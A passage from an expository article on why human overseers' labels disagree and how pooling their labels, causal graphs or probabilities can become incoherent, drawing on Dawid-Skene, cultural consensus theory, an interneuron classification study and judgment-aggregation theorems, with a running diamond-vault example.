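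The best-documented differences are therefore the less important ones for a direct translator, which depends on what an overseer means by "tear marks" and not on how common the overseer thinks they are. There is much less evidence about differences in meaning, and merging similar terms in the seabed and fishery studies would have removed many such differences. None of these researchers showed several experts the same pigs and asked which ones had tear marks.

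## Finding out why labels differ: carelessness, knowledge or meaning

A labeling project can run the test that those studies left out by showing one example to several overseers and comparing their answers. If two answers differ, one overseer may have been careless, or may have lacked a fact or expertise that the other had. Or they may mean different things by a word in the question. Finding out which matters because a remedy for one cause can do harm when the cause is another. A majority vote removes most careless errors, but if the overseers mean different things, it discards the smaller group's concept.

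Researchers can separate these explanations in stages. First, they have each overseer label some examples twice, which measures carelessness. Then they give everyone the same facts and see how much disagreement remains. Finally, they test whether a single set of correct answers, called an *answer key*, could account for everyone's labels.

### Labeling the same example twice

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each one an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned the finch, for example, judged whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, then did the same for 35 other pairs. Every pair came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time.

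That figure gives a rough error rate. If a person slips with probability e each time, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, the two answers match with probability (1 − e)² + e². This equals 0.88 when e is about 6.4%.

Two overseers who mean the same thing, know the same things and slip equally often should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves. At 88%, carelessness explains disagreement on 12% of examples. Suppose a project finds that its two overseers disagree on 31%. Let d be the share of examples on which they would disagree even if neither ever slipped. A slip by one of them can hide such a disagreement, or create one where there was none, so

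0.31 = 0.88d + 0.12(1 − d)

and d is 0.25. They have a real difference on a quarter of the examples.

The estimate needs a fair number of repeats, since even with 100 repeated examples the 95% margin of error around 88% is about six points either way. The repeats should also be far enough apart that people can't rely on remembering their first answer, which was a risk in Marti and colleagues' experiment because both answers came from one session. Repeats reveal only unstable answers. Someone who misreads the instructions will probably misread them twice, and an expert who heard a mistranslated question, as may have happened in the swine fever study, can give the same answer to the wrong question each time.

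### Giving everyone the same facts

The next step in the vault example would be to show both overseers the diamond's whole history. If they had disagreed because one of them hadn't noticed a thief, they should now agree. If they now disagree on 16% of examples, and their slip rates haven't changed, the same equation gives a d of about 5%. In that case, missing facts caused most of the original difference.

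Overseers can take different facts from the same record, so a project should also ask them about the facts directly, such as whether the diamond was in the vault at noon and whether anybody touched the camera. Two people who answer all of these questions alike and still disagree about "kept safe" probably differ over what the phrase covers. This works best on examples that the project staged or whose outcome it learned later, because it then knows the facts and can give them to the overseers.

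Teaching people expertise is harder than giving them facts about a single example. Richardson (2004), in *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases*, tried to teach it to nine computer users who were familiar with printing but not with the details of how Windows does it. Each received a list of the 76 variables in Microsoft's network for diagnosing printer faults and wrote down the direct causes of each one. Richardson then let them study the real network, explained why its arrows were there, and asked them to repeat the task. Including both rounds, the work took each person two to five hours.

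Richardson wanted more knowledgeable experts and scored both rounds against Microsoft's network. An oversight project would instead compare the participants with one another in each round. Agreement in the second round would still be hard to interpret. People who have studied somebody's network have learned facts about printers and also one particular way of dividing the subject into variables, which they may have adopted in place of their own. Giving overseers facts about the individual example is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their categories.

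### What happens if there is assumed to be one right answer

Projects that collect several labels per example usually want a single answer for each. Many use some version of a method from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patients' records. The method estimates how often each observer is wrong when the right answers are unknown.

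The method gives each overseer a table of error rates. One entry might be the probability that this overseer says "no" when the true answer is "yes". It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two calculations. One estimates everybody's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guess. The other uses those rates to update the guess:

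P(truth is c, given the labels) ∝ P(c) × the product, over all overseers, of P(that overseer's label, given truth c)

The calculations continue until the numbers stop changing.

This can do much better than a majority vote. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, a careful overseer is wrong 5% of the time, and two careless ones are each wrong 40% of the time. The careful overseer says "yes" and the other two say "no". The formula compares 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 with 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 and gives "yes" a probability of 89%, while a majority vote would choose "no".

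Problems arise when a careful overseer means something different by the same words. Suppose five overseers label 100 days in the vault, knowing everything that happened and making no mistakes. Four use "kept safe" like overseer A, the insurer, and one uses it like overseer B, the museum registrar.

| What happened | Days | Each of the four insurers | The registrar | Truth according to the method |
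|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond never left | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody took it and kept it | 20 | no | no | no |
| Somebody took it and put it back | 30 | yes | no | yes |

By this reckoning, the diamond was safe on 80 days, and the registrar wrongly said "no" on 30 of them, an error rate of 37.5%. The insurers have an error rate of zero. If two more registrars replace two of the insurers, the inferred truth for the last row becomes "no", even though nobody has changed their mind. Each remaining insurer is now wrong on 30 of the 50 days when the diamond was supposedly not safe, or 60%, and the registrars are never wrong.

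A careless person who wrote "no" on 30 of those 80 days at random would have the same error rate as the registrar. Having both people label the examples again would tell them apart, because the registrar would repeat every label and the careless person wouldn't. Reading through an overseer's supposed errors also helps. The registrar's all involve a diamond that somebody took and returned, while a careless person's would show no such pattern.

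If a team has at least two registrars, how often they err together is another clue. The method assumes that overseers' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. In a team of four insurers and two registrars, each registrar is "wrong" on 30 of the 80 safe days. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 14% of the safe days (0.375 × 0.375), or 11 days. In fact, they are both "wrong" on the same 30 days. A blurred picture can also make two people err together, which is a good reason to give everyone the facts first.

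### One network from several fallible experts

Richardson and Domingos's *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts* applies the same assumption to arrows in Bayesian networks. It treats each expert's graph as a distorted copy of a single true graph, in which the expert may have left out a true arrow, reversed it, or added a false one. It assumes that experts make these errors independently. For each possible state of an arrow, the method multiplies together the probabilities of the experts' statements, much as Dawid and Skene do with labels. Data can then refine the result.

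If the assumption is right, combining a few mediocre experts can improve accuracy a lot. For four standard networks, Richardson simulated experts who deleted or reversed half the true arrows and added about as many false ones. A single expert's graph closed 47% to 57% of the gap in accuracy between a network with no arrows and one with the correct arrows. Ten experts together closed 93% to 98%. Richardson created these experts by distorting the same graph, so the results don't show whether real experts fit the assumption.

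When experts really think differently, the same arithmetic can turn a split into near certainty. In the simulations, an expert draws a true arrow correctly with probability 0.5 and omits it with probability 0.4, but draws a particular false arrow with probability only 0.025. Before any expert answers, the method gives an arrow in each direction a 5% chance. Suppose five out of ten experts draw an arrow from smoking to breathlessness and the other five draw no arrow between the two. The probability that the arrow exists is then above 99.9%, because the model assumes that experts often forget arrows and rarely invent them. That would be reasonable if the other five had forgotten the arrow, but not if they believed that smoking causes breathlessness only through lung disease.

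The nine printer users provided useful knowledge. When Richardson fitted probabilities to the graph that the method inferred from all nine, the resulting network was more accurate than every individual's network except the best one. A printer is a favourable case, though, because which faults cause which symptoms doesn't depend on who is asked. The test data also came from Microsoft's network, which was therefore correct by construction.

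*Exploiting Experts' Knowledge for Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Amirkhani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2016) lets error rates differ between experts. It describes each expert by three numbers: how often they draw a true arrow correctly, how often they draw it backwards, and how often they rightly leave a pair of variables unconnected. Seven radiologists filled in a grid for 16 variables concerned with breast cancer, marking an arrow or no arrow, or leaving the cell blank if they had no idea. The researchers compared the results with a network they had built earlier with other radiologists and had also used to generate the data.

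| How the graph was made | Average number of wrong, missing or reversed arrows |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the radiologists, no data | 32.0 |
| Data and radiologists, everyone treated as infallible | 23.2 |
| Data and radiologists, with accuracies estimated from their answers | 20.3 |
| Data alone | 8.8 |
| Data and radiologists, averaging over possible accuracies | 7.3 |
| Data and radiologists, with the group's true average accuracy for everyone | 7.1 |

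Estimating each radiologist's accuracy from their answers produced more than twice as many errors as ignoring the radiologists. The two best methods used the radiologists' opinions but started from the group's average accuracy, which Amirkhani and colleagues had calculated from the reference network. A project without a trusted reference would have to guess this average. When the researchers added errors to it, averaging over possible accuracies handled them better than assigning every radiologist the same accuracy.

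They attribute the success of the group average to the radiologists' similar accuracy. But accuracy varied widely, with individual radiologists correctly drawing between 17% and 91% of the true arrows. It may matter more that the radiologists differed from the reference network in the same way. On average, they drew an arrow for a third of the pairs it leaves unconnected. Some may have drawn indirect influences as if they were direct, a confusion that was also easy to make in the survey about the Asia network. A method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will do badly if people share an unintended reading of the question. Radiologists also helped build the reference network, so some of the 32 "errors" could be differences between two groups of experts.

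### Testing for a single answer key

All these methods assume that each question has one true answer, and they estimate people's errors. Anthropologists had a similar problem when they asked members of a community questions such as which illnesses are contagious. They didn't know the community's answers in advance and couldn't be sure that its members shared a single set of answers. In 1986 Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published *cultural consensus theory*, which estimates how well each person knows the shared answers and checks whether the answers are shared at all.

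In its simplest form, the theory covers yes-or-no questions. Person i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers in the key and otherwise guesses, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. Two people, i and j, then give matching answers with probability

Mᵢⱼ = (1 + Dᵢ × Dⱼ) ÷ 2, so 2Mᵢⱼ − 1 = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

For example, two people who know 80% and 50% of the key should match on 70% of the questions. Correcting that agreement for guessing gives 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, the product of 0.8 and 0.5. If everyone draws on the same key, one number per person, the share of the key they know, is enough to explain the corrected agreements for all pairs.

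An *eigenvalue* analysis checks whether there is a single shared key. It breaks the table into separate patterns of agreement, and each eigenvalue measures how much one pattern contributes. A single key produces one pattern, so the first eigenvalue should be large and the others close to zero. By a common rule of thumb, researchers accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and nobody's estimated knowledge is negative.

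Suppose three insurers and three registrars judge the same 100 days in the vault. Members of the same group always match, so their corrected agreement is 1. An insurer and a registrar match only on the 70 days without a returned diamond, so their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4. In practice the analyst has to estimate each person's agreement with themselves, but here it is 1 because nobody makes careless mistakes. The pattern that all six share has an eigenvalue equal to the sum of each overseer's agreements, 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2. In the pattern that separates the two groups, agreements across groups count negatively, so the eigenvalue is 3 × 1 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.8. These are the only two eigenvalues above zero, and their ratio is 2.3, so the team fails the test.

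| Team | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six insurers | 6.0 | 0 | no second pattern |
| Five insurers, one registrar | 5.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Four insurers, two registrars | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Three insurers, three registrars | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The lone registrar in the second row disagrees with the others on 30 days out of 100, yet the team passes comfortably. With two such registrars out of six, it still passes narrowly. A project that checks only whether the ratio exceeds three can therefore miss a minority concept. It would then treat the minority as people who don't know the key well, which is the mistake it was trying to avoid.

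The choice of examples matters as much as the make-up of the team. If two equal groups have concepts that give different answers on a share r of the examples, the ratio is (1 − r) ÷ r. With 10 returned diamonds in 100 days instead of 30, the evenly split team has a ratio of 9. With none, no test could find the difference. So before running the test, a project should look for many cases where reasonable people might disagree and include them.

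The second pattern also shows who belongs together. In the evenly split team, it gives the insurers one sign and the registrars the other. The project can then pull out the examples on which the groups differ and ask each group to explain. Slips don't create a pattern like this. If everybody slips equally often, all agreement between people shrinks by the same factor, and the ratio stays the same once the analyst has allowed for that. But two groups trained from different textbooks could produce the same eigenvalues as two groups with different concepts, so the test can't replace giving everyone the same facts.

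### Forty-two experts and 320 neurons

López-Cruz, Larrañaga and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian network modeling of the consensus between experts*, analysed a case in which many specialists did label the same examples. Interneurons are nerve cells with short axons, the fibres that carry a cell's signals. Those in the cortex come in many shapes, and neuroscientists have not agreed on definitions that separate the types. The researchers asked 48 experts from around the world to classify 320 of these cells from cats, humans, monkeys, mice, rabbits and rats. The analysis covers only the 42 experts who finished.

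A website showed the experts each cell and, where available, its place in the cortex. They could rotate most of the cells as three-dimensional models and read definitions of the types. They first decided whether the picture was clear enough to classify the cell. If so, they recorded whether its axon stayed within one layer of the cortex, whether it stayed within a column 300 micrometres wide, and whether the branches that receive signals sat at the centre of the axon or to one side. For some cells, they also recorded a direction. Finally, they picked one of nine named types or "Other".

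Everyone had the same facts about each cell but not the same training. An earlier analysis of these labels found reasonably high agreement about general shape but remarkable disagreement about some of the types.

López-Cruz and colleagues then built a Bayesian network for each expert from that expert's labels. A program took the expert's 320 sets of answers and added arrows between features one at a time for as long as the network's fit improved, then removed arrows wherever that improved the fit. The networks in the swine fever and seabed studies were instead elicited from people. A network learned from labels describes which answers tend to go together when an expert labels, and the expert might draw a quite different one if asked how the features depend on each other.

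Almost all of the 42 networks linked the column question to the cell's type, and none linked it to the position of the receiving branches. But only about half had a direct link between whether a cell could be classified and whether its axon stayed within one layer, and a similar share had a link between whether a cell could be classified and the column question.

The researchers take these splits as a sign that the experts' disagreements show up in the structure of their networks. The two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. If an expert judged a cell unclassifiable in the first question, the website disabled the remaining questions, and the researchers filled in each one with the value "Dummy". A dummy value for the layer, the column or the type therefore reveals the answer to the first question. A network can link the first question to the layer either directly or through the type,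 and the choice may depend on which arrow the program happened to add first.

Fortunately, the rest of the analysis doesn't depend on the arrows. For each expert, the researchers calculated the probability of every permitted combination of answers, 121 in all. They checked eight other ways of learning the networks, and these probabilities barely changed. They then measured the distance between two experts' lists of probabilities, p and q, with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

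JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log(p ÷ m) over all combinations, with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no combination in common.

To find groups, the program picked six experts at random as centres, assigned everyone to the nearest centre, and replaced each centre with a logarithmic pool of its members (a kind of geometric average). It repeated the last two steps until the groups stopped changing.

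| Group | Experts | How they labeled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Judged about half the cells too unclear to classify |
| 2 | 15 | Used broad categories, most often "common basket" (30% of cells) |
| 3 | 4 | Tried to tell all the types apart, including the difficult ones |
| 4 | 12 | Used broad categories, most often "common type" (40%) |
| 5 | 7 | Made fine distinctions, but often chose "Other" (22%) |
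| 6 | 1 | Never recorded an axon that crossed layers |

The researchers chose six groups because they could tell these groups apart and describe them. The program would have returned four or ten groups if asked to, so the study doesn't establish that neuroscientists have six ways of classifying interneurons. The researchers also looked for a connection between the groups and where the experts worked. They found none, but with 42 people they could have detected only a strong connection.

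Each group received its own network, and the researchers joined the six in a *mixture*. The probability of a combination of answers x is

P(x) = π₁P₁(x) + π₂P₂(x) + … + π₆P₆(x)

where P₁ is the first group's network and π₁ is its share of the experts, 3 out of 42. The mixture can give one overall answer, but it also keeps the groups' networks, so a user can see where an answer came from. For cells called "common basket", the mixture gives a 55% chance that the axon crosses layers and a 45% chance that it doesn't. That looks as if everyone is unsure. But group 3 gives an 82% chance that such an axon stays within one layer, while groups 2 and 4 consider crossing more likely.

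Experts disagree little about other cell types. For a "Martinotti" cell, each of the first five groups puts the chance that the axon crosses layers at 94% or more. Experts who disagree about one category can evidently agree about a related one, so people running a project shouldn't expect one grouping of overseers to work for every concept.

The groups reflect how often experts gave each combination of answers, not which cells they gave it to. Two experts could each call 96 of the 320 cells "common basket" and have the same network without having picked any of the same cells. Differences between groups are more informative. Experts in group 1 called about 51% of cells unclassifiable, compared with 7% or less in the other groups. A typical member of group 1 must therefore disagree with a typical member of any other group about at least 140 cells, however much their answers overlap.

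The descriptions suggest different causes. Group 1 may demand a clearer picture before answering, like the guard who skips a question when less than 99% sure. Group 5 seems to reject the vocabulary. Groups 2 and 4 could mean different things by "common basket" and "common type", or they could have the same concepts but see different features in the pictures. Each expert answered the questions about each cell only once, so the data don't show how much of any difference is due to carelessness. The researchers could have said much more about the causes if they had included 30 cells twice and then asked members of groups 2 and 4 to talk through a few disputed ones.

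### Everyday words

Even specialists admit that definitions in the study of interneurons are unsettled. Marti and colleagues tested whether people also differ over words like "finch" and "whale". Their experiment avoids two weaknesses of the neuron study, because it repeated questions and the researchers didn't set the number of groups themselves. Their method favors a small number of groups, but adds another whenever that explains people's answers sufficiently better. They set the expected rate of agreement between two people in one group at 88%, the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, so ordinary slips shouldn't produce extra groups.

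With about 90 people for each word, Marti and colleagues found between 5 and 13 groups for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. To estimate how many groups exist in the wider population, they used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a sample missed. They conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

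They also report that agreement between different people averaged 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the word. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 88%, because they can't be plain percentages of matching answers. On a question with two options, about half of all pairs of people match even when the group splits evenly, so a figure of 33% must come from some other calculation. The groups are better evidence that people's labels differ for reasons besides carelessness.

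It is less clear whether these differences are about meaning. A person who says that a finch is more like a whale than a penguin is may have an unusual idea of finches, or may have been thinking of a different kind of similarity. The researchers tried to address this with a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" They found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. As the researchers acknowledge, that disagreement could also be about the word "graceful". Nobody had to decide whether a particular animal was a seal, which is the kind of judgement a labeler makes.

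The groups also may not correspond to separate meanings, even when the method finds thirteen of them for an animal. The method treats a person's answers to different questions as unrelated once the person's group is known. If people vary gradually, with some paying a little more attention to habitat and others to body shape, it will divide that continuous range into pieces and count each piece as a group.

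The most useful result for an oversight project may be that people were poor judges of how common their own answers were. After each answer, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. On average they guessed about two thirds, almost regardless of the actual level of agreement, until it passed about 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared thought they were in the majority. An overseer with an unusual concept of "kept safe" is therefore unlikely to flag the returned diamond as a difficult case. If a project assigns each example to one person and relies on that person to report doubts, the people running it may never find out that their overseers disagree.

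## When pooled answers stop being coherent

A project may still pool its overseers' answers after finding that they disagree. *Pooling* combines several people's labels, probabilities or networks into one, usually by majority vote or averaging. The pooled answers should form a *coherent target*, which is a set of training answers that a single consistent model could have produced.

Pooled answers can be incoherent even when every overseer is coherent. The combined labels can contradict one another, the arrows can form a loop that a Bayesian network can't contain, and the probabilities can make variables dependent that every overseer believes are independent. A reporter trained on these results would learn answers that nobody's conceptual model produces.

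### Three votes on a secure vault

Suppose three overseers agree that the vault is "secure" exactly when the diamond is inside and nobody has touched the camera, and disagree only about whether each condition is met.

| | Diamond inside | Camera untouched | Vault secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overseer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second overseer | yes | no | no |
| Third overseer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

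The majority answers are that the diamond is inside, the camera is untouched, and the vault is not secure. Together they contradict the definition of "secure" that all three overseers share, even though each overseer's own answers follow it.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. A majority can accept each point while a different majority rejects liability. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the same problem among people who evaluate an AI's outputs. The evaluators agree that the AI should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful, but a majority finds an output safe,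 a majority finds it helpful, and a majority votes against giving it.

To estimate how often this could happen, suppose the vault is secure and each overseer judges each of the two facts correctly with probability 0.9, with all judgments independent. With three overseers, the contradiction appears when one gets both facts right, one is wrong only about the diamond, and one is wrong only about the camera. The overseers can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6 × 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 4%. If each judgment is right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to about 12%.

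More overseers would help in the first case but make the second much worse. Someone who is right about each fact 60% of the time calls the vault secure only 36% of the time. Among 101 such people, the majority will nearly always be right about the diamond and about the camera, but will also nearly always deny that the vault is secure. The contradiction appears about 96% of the time.

Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that if people judge independently, are equally skilled, and are more likely than not to be right on every yes-or-no question, the majority's answers all become correct as the group grows. Contradictions then disappear, because correct answers are consistent with one another. The 60% overseers don't meet these conditions on "secure". Dietrich and List call the assumptions very unrealistic, since people share evidence that can mislead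 them together. The result also assumes that each question has one correct answer, so it doesn't help when overseers mean different things by a word.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit prove that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that combine several people's answers into one set and meet three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of answers in which each person is consistent (*universal domain*). It must treat everyone's answers alike, regardless of who gave them (*anonymity*). The pooled answer to each question must depend only on people's answers to that question, in the same way for every question (*systematicity*). No such rule always produces a complete, consistent set of answers that includes everything that follows from it. The theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate claims and their conjunction,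 as they do for the vault.

Under these conditions, whether the rule accepts a claim can depend only on how many of the three overseers support it. In the table, exactly two overseers support each of the claims "the diamond is inside", "the camera is untouched" and "the vault is not secure", so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the definition. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the vault is secure, which implies that the diamond is inside, a claim it has rejected.

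Systematicity is the most debatable of the three conditions, because "secure" is defined by the other two questions and might deserve different treatment. Dietrich and List's newer theorem doesn't require the same treatment for every question. It requires that the pooled answer to each question depend only on people's answers to that question, and that a pooled answer stay the same if one more person switches to it. It also assumes that when a group divides between two complete sets of answers, the rule doesn't favour either set because of its content. No rule can meet these weaker conditions along with universal domain, anonymity and consistency when three or more questions are linked as the vault questions are.

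The newer theorem also covers questions with numerical answers. In one of its examples, three economists estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Second economist | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Third economist | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
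| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

In every economist's row, the first two numbers multiply to give the last. But multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, and multiplying their averages gives 3,090 billion, neither of which matches the last column. Replacing yes-or-no labels with numerical ratings therefore doesn't remove the problem.

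### Consistent answers and what they cost

Rules that give up one of the conditions can produce consistent labels. For the three votes on the vault, they produce different ones.

| Rule | Inside | Untouched | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two facts, then derive "secure" | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote on "secure", then on "inside", and derive the rest | yes | no | no |
| Vote on "secure", then on "untouched", and derive the rest | no | yes | no |
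| Accept only answers with more than two-thirds support | – | – | – |
| Choose the consistent answers closest to everyone's | tie | tie | tie |

The first rule, *premise-based voting*, suits the vault because the definition determines which questions come first. It also does well when overseers are only moderately reliable. With the 101 overseers who are each right 60% of the time, it gives the correct answer, that the vault is secure, about 96% of the time.

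Premise-based voting can, however, reach a conclusion that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who will give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three reject the proposal. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so premise-based voting approves the proposal. In the vault, a checklist with three items could likewise produce the label "secure" when every overseer believes the vault is insecure, each for a different reason. A project that uses this rule should at least look at the cases in which the derived label contradicts most people's direct answer.

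Premise-based voting can also reward dishonest answers. The second overseer believes the vault is not secure, but the rule labels it secure. By falsely answering that the diamond isn't inside, the overseer can swing the vote on that question and get the label "not secure". Dietrich and List prove that any rule that accepts all consistent answers and never rewards such misreporting must pool each question separately, which brings back the original difficulty. Misreporting is less of a concern with labelers who have no stake in the result than with a panel whose members want a particular system approved or blocked.

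For other concepts, it may be unclear which questions are the premises. One overseer may judge whether an answer is honest by checking its separate claims, while another may form an overall impression and then look for the claim that went wrong. Among the rules in the table that start with "secure", each possible order reproduces a different overseer's answers, so the order matters a great deal.

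A high threshold avoids the choice by leaving questions open. With k linked questions, accepting only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports rules out contradictions. For the three vault questions, that means more than two thirds, so all three overseers would have to agree. They don't agree on any of the three questions, so the project gets no labels for the cases its overseers disagree about.

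Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the consistent set of answers that is closest to the overseers' reports. If distance is the number of reported answers that would have to change, adopting any one overseer's full set requires four changes, and every other consistent set requires more. The rule therefore needs a tie-break to choose between the three overseers.

Enforcing consistency can change many of the labels given to real disagreements. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi et al., 2026) tests a method on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. A language model extracts the reasoning in the comments, and a logic solver looks for the verdict that fits as much of it as possible. This verdict differed from the most popular one 62% of the time. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system's results 86% of the time, which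 suggests that popularity was often a poor guide to the arguments. But some of the difference could come from how the language model read the comments rather than from enforcing consistency.

List and Pettit report that majority voting always gives consistent answers if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say "yes" are on one side of those who say "no". The majority then gives the same answers as the person in the middle. Overseers who differ only in how strict they are might line up this way. The three in the vault can't, because whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both of the others on at least one question.

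### A loop made of sensible arrows

Voting on a network's arrows has a similar problem. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) imagine an aid agency that asks three experts what causes famine in a region. The variables are crop yields (A), famine (B) and political conflict (C).

| Expert | Graph | A → B | B → C | C → A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A → B → C | yes | yes | no |
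| Second | B → C → A | no | yes | yes |
| Third | C → A → B | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | loop | yes | yes | yes |

Each arrow has two votes out of three. Together the arrows form a loop from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields, so the result isn't a Bayesian network. The product rule can't assign probabilities to it, because each variable's table depends on another variable in the loop, which leaves no variable to start from.

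If no two experts draw an arrow between the same two variables in opposite directions, comparing their graphs one pair of variables at a time will reveal no contradictions about direction. The researchers reported none for the seabed maps, and they kept nearly every arrow that anyone drew. Merging graphs this way can still create a loop, even when each arrow seems harmless. To detect a loop, a project has to follow the arrows around the merged graph.

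Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem is general. With three or more variables, no rule can accept every possible set of loop-free graphs, always return a loop-free graph, and avoid simply copying one fixed expert, if it also treats each arrow separately and has no bias for or against including it. They discuss several ways out:

- If everyone agrees on the order in which events happen, and causes must come before effects, no vote can create a loop. Crop yields, famine and conflict may affect one another over several years, so the agency might need separate variables for this year's conflict and next year's harvest.
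- With m variables, the agency can require more than (m − 1)/m of the experts to support an arrow. Seven radiologists judging 16 variables, as in the breast cancer study, would have to be unanimous. The result may have hardly any arrows.
- The agency can decide the arrows one at a time and reject any that would complete a loop. In the famine example, it would reject whichever of the three arrows came last, so whoever sets the order chooses the graph.
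- It can look for the loop-free graph that differs from the experts' graphs on the fewest arrows. Here all three experts' own graphs tie.

Requiring strong support for each arrow has another drawback, because leaving an arrow out is also a claim that there is no direct effect. Suppose three overseers all believe that a power cut makes theft more likely, but one thinks it does so by disabling the alarm, another by unlocking the door, and the third by distracting the guard. Each draws two arrows, and no arrow gets more than one vote. A majority graph would have no path from power cuts to theft, although all three overseers believe there is one. Bradley and colleagues describe this kind of case and offer no solution.

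One person's answers can also form a loop. *Causal Order* (2023) reports that language models often produce loops when asked about variables two at a time. Asking about three at a time, and requiring that the three don't form a loop, gave more accurate orders with both language models and human annotators. Questions about larger groups of variables could therefore prevent some loops before pooling, but they can't help if each expert is consistent, as in the famine example.

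### A consensus that claims less

Another approach combines the independences that the graphs imply instead of counting votes for each arrow. *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) defines a consensus structure as a graph without loops that implies only independences implied by every expert's graph, and that needs as few parameters as possible.

In the famine example, the first expert's graph implies that crop yields and conflict are independent once famine is known. The second implies that famine and crop yields are independent once conflict is known, and the third that conflict and famine are independent once crop yields are known. The three graphs have no independence in common, so the consensus has to connect every pair of variables. If the variables are yes-or-no, each expert's graph needs five parameters and the consensus needs seven, as many as a complete list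 of probabilities. The consensus is coherent, but it no longer contains any information about how the variables are connected.

Peña proves that a consensus structure may not be unique. Two graphs over four variables can have two consensus structures that need equally many parameters but imply different independences, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other. He also proves that finding a consensus structure is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast for every large case. A common shortcut is to choose an order for the variables, redraw each expert's graph to follow that order without adding any independences, and combine all the arrows from the redrawn graphs. A poor order adds many unnecessary arrows.

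Recent methods give up part of the guarantee to keep the result usable. *Bayesian Network Structural Consensus via Greedy Min-Cut Analysis* (2025) notes that strict merging often produces dense graphs, especially with many experts or very different ones, and instead selects arrows by a score. *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning* (2026) limits *treewidth*, a measure of how tangled a graph is, because the time for exact calculations can grow exponentially with it. Within that limit, the method searches for the graph closest on average to the experts' graphs. Removing an arrow makes the network easier to use, but it can introduce an independence that some or all of the experts reject.

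### Two ways to average probabilities

Even if everyone agrees on the structure, their probabilities may not combine well. Suppose two security experts both believe that whether the vault's alarm works is independent of whether its lock works. The first thinks each has a 90% chance of working, and the second thinks each has a 10% chance.

There are two standard ways to pool their beliefs. Let s be a complete state of affairs, such as "the alarm works and the lock doesn't", and let w₁ to wₙ be the experts' weights, which add up to one. The *linear pool* is a weighted average, like the mixture of the neuron experts' networks:

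P(s) = w₁P₁(s) + w₂P₂(s) + … + wₙPₙ(s)

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its expert's weight, and rescales the results:

P(s) = P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of these products over all states, which makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. With equal weights, the security experts' beliefs combine as follows.

| | First expert | Second expert | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
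|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Only the alarm works | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Only the lock works | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Neither works | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Both pools give the alarm and the lock each a 50% chance of working. If the two were independent, the chance that both work would be 25% (0.5 × 0.5), but the linear pool gives 41%. Under the linear pool, learning that the alarm works raises the probability that the lock works from 50% to 82%, although both experts consider the alarm irrelevant to the lock.

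Let p₁ and p₂ be the experts' probabilities for the alarm, and q₁ and q₂ their probabilities for the lock. The linear pool's departure from independence is then

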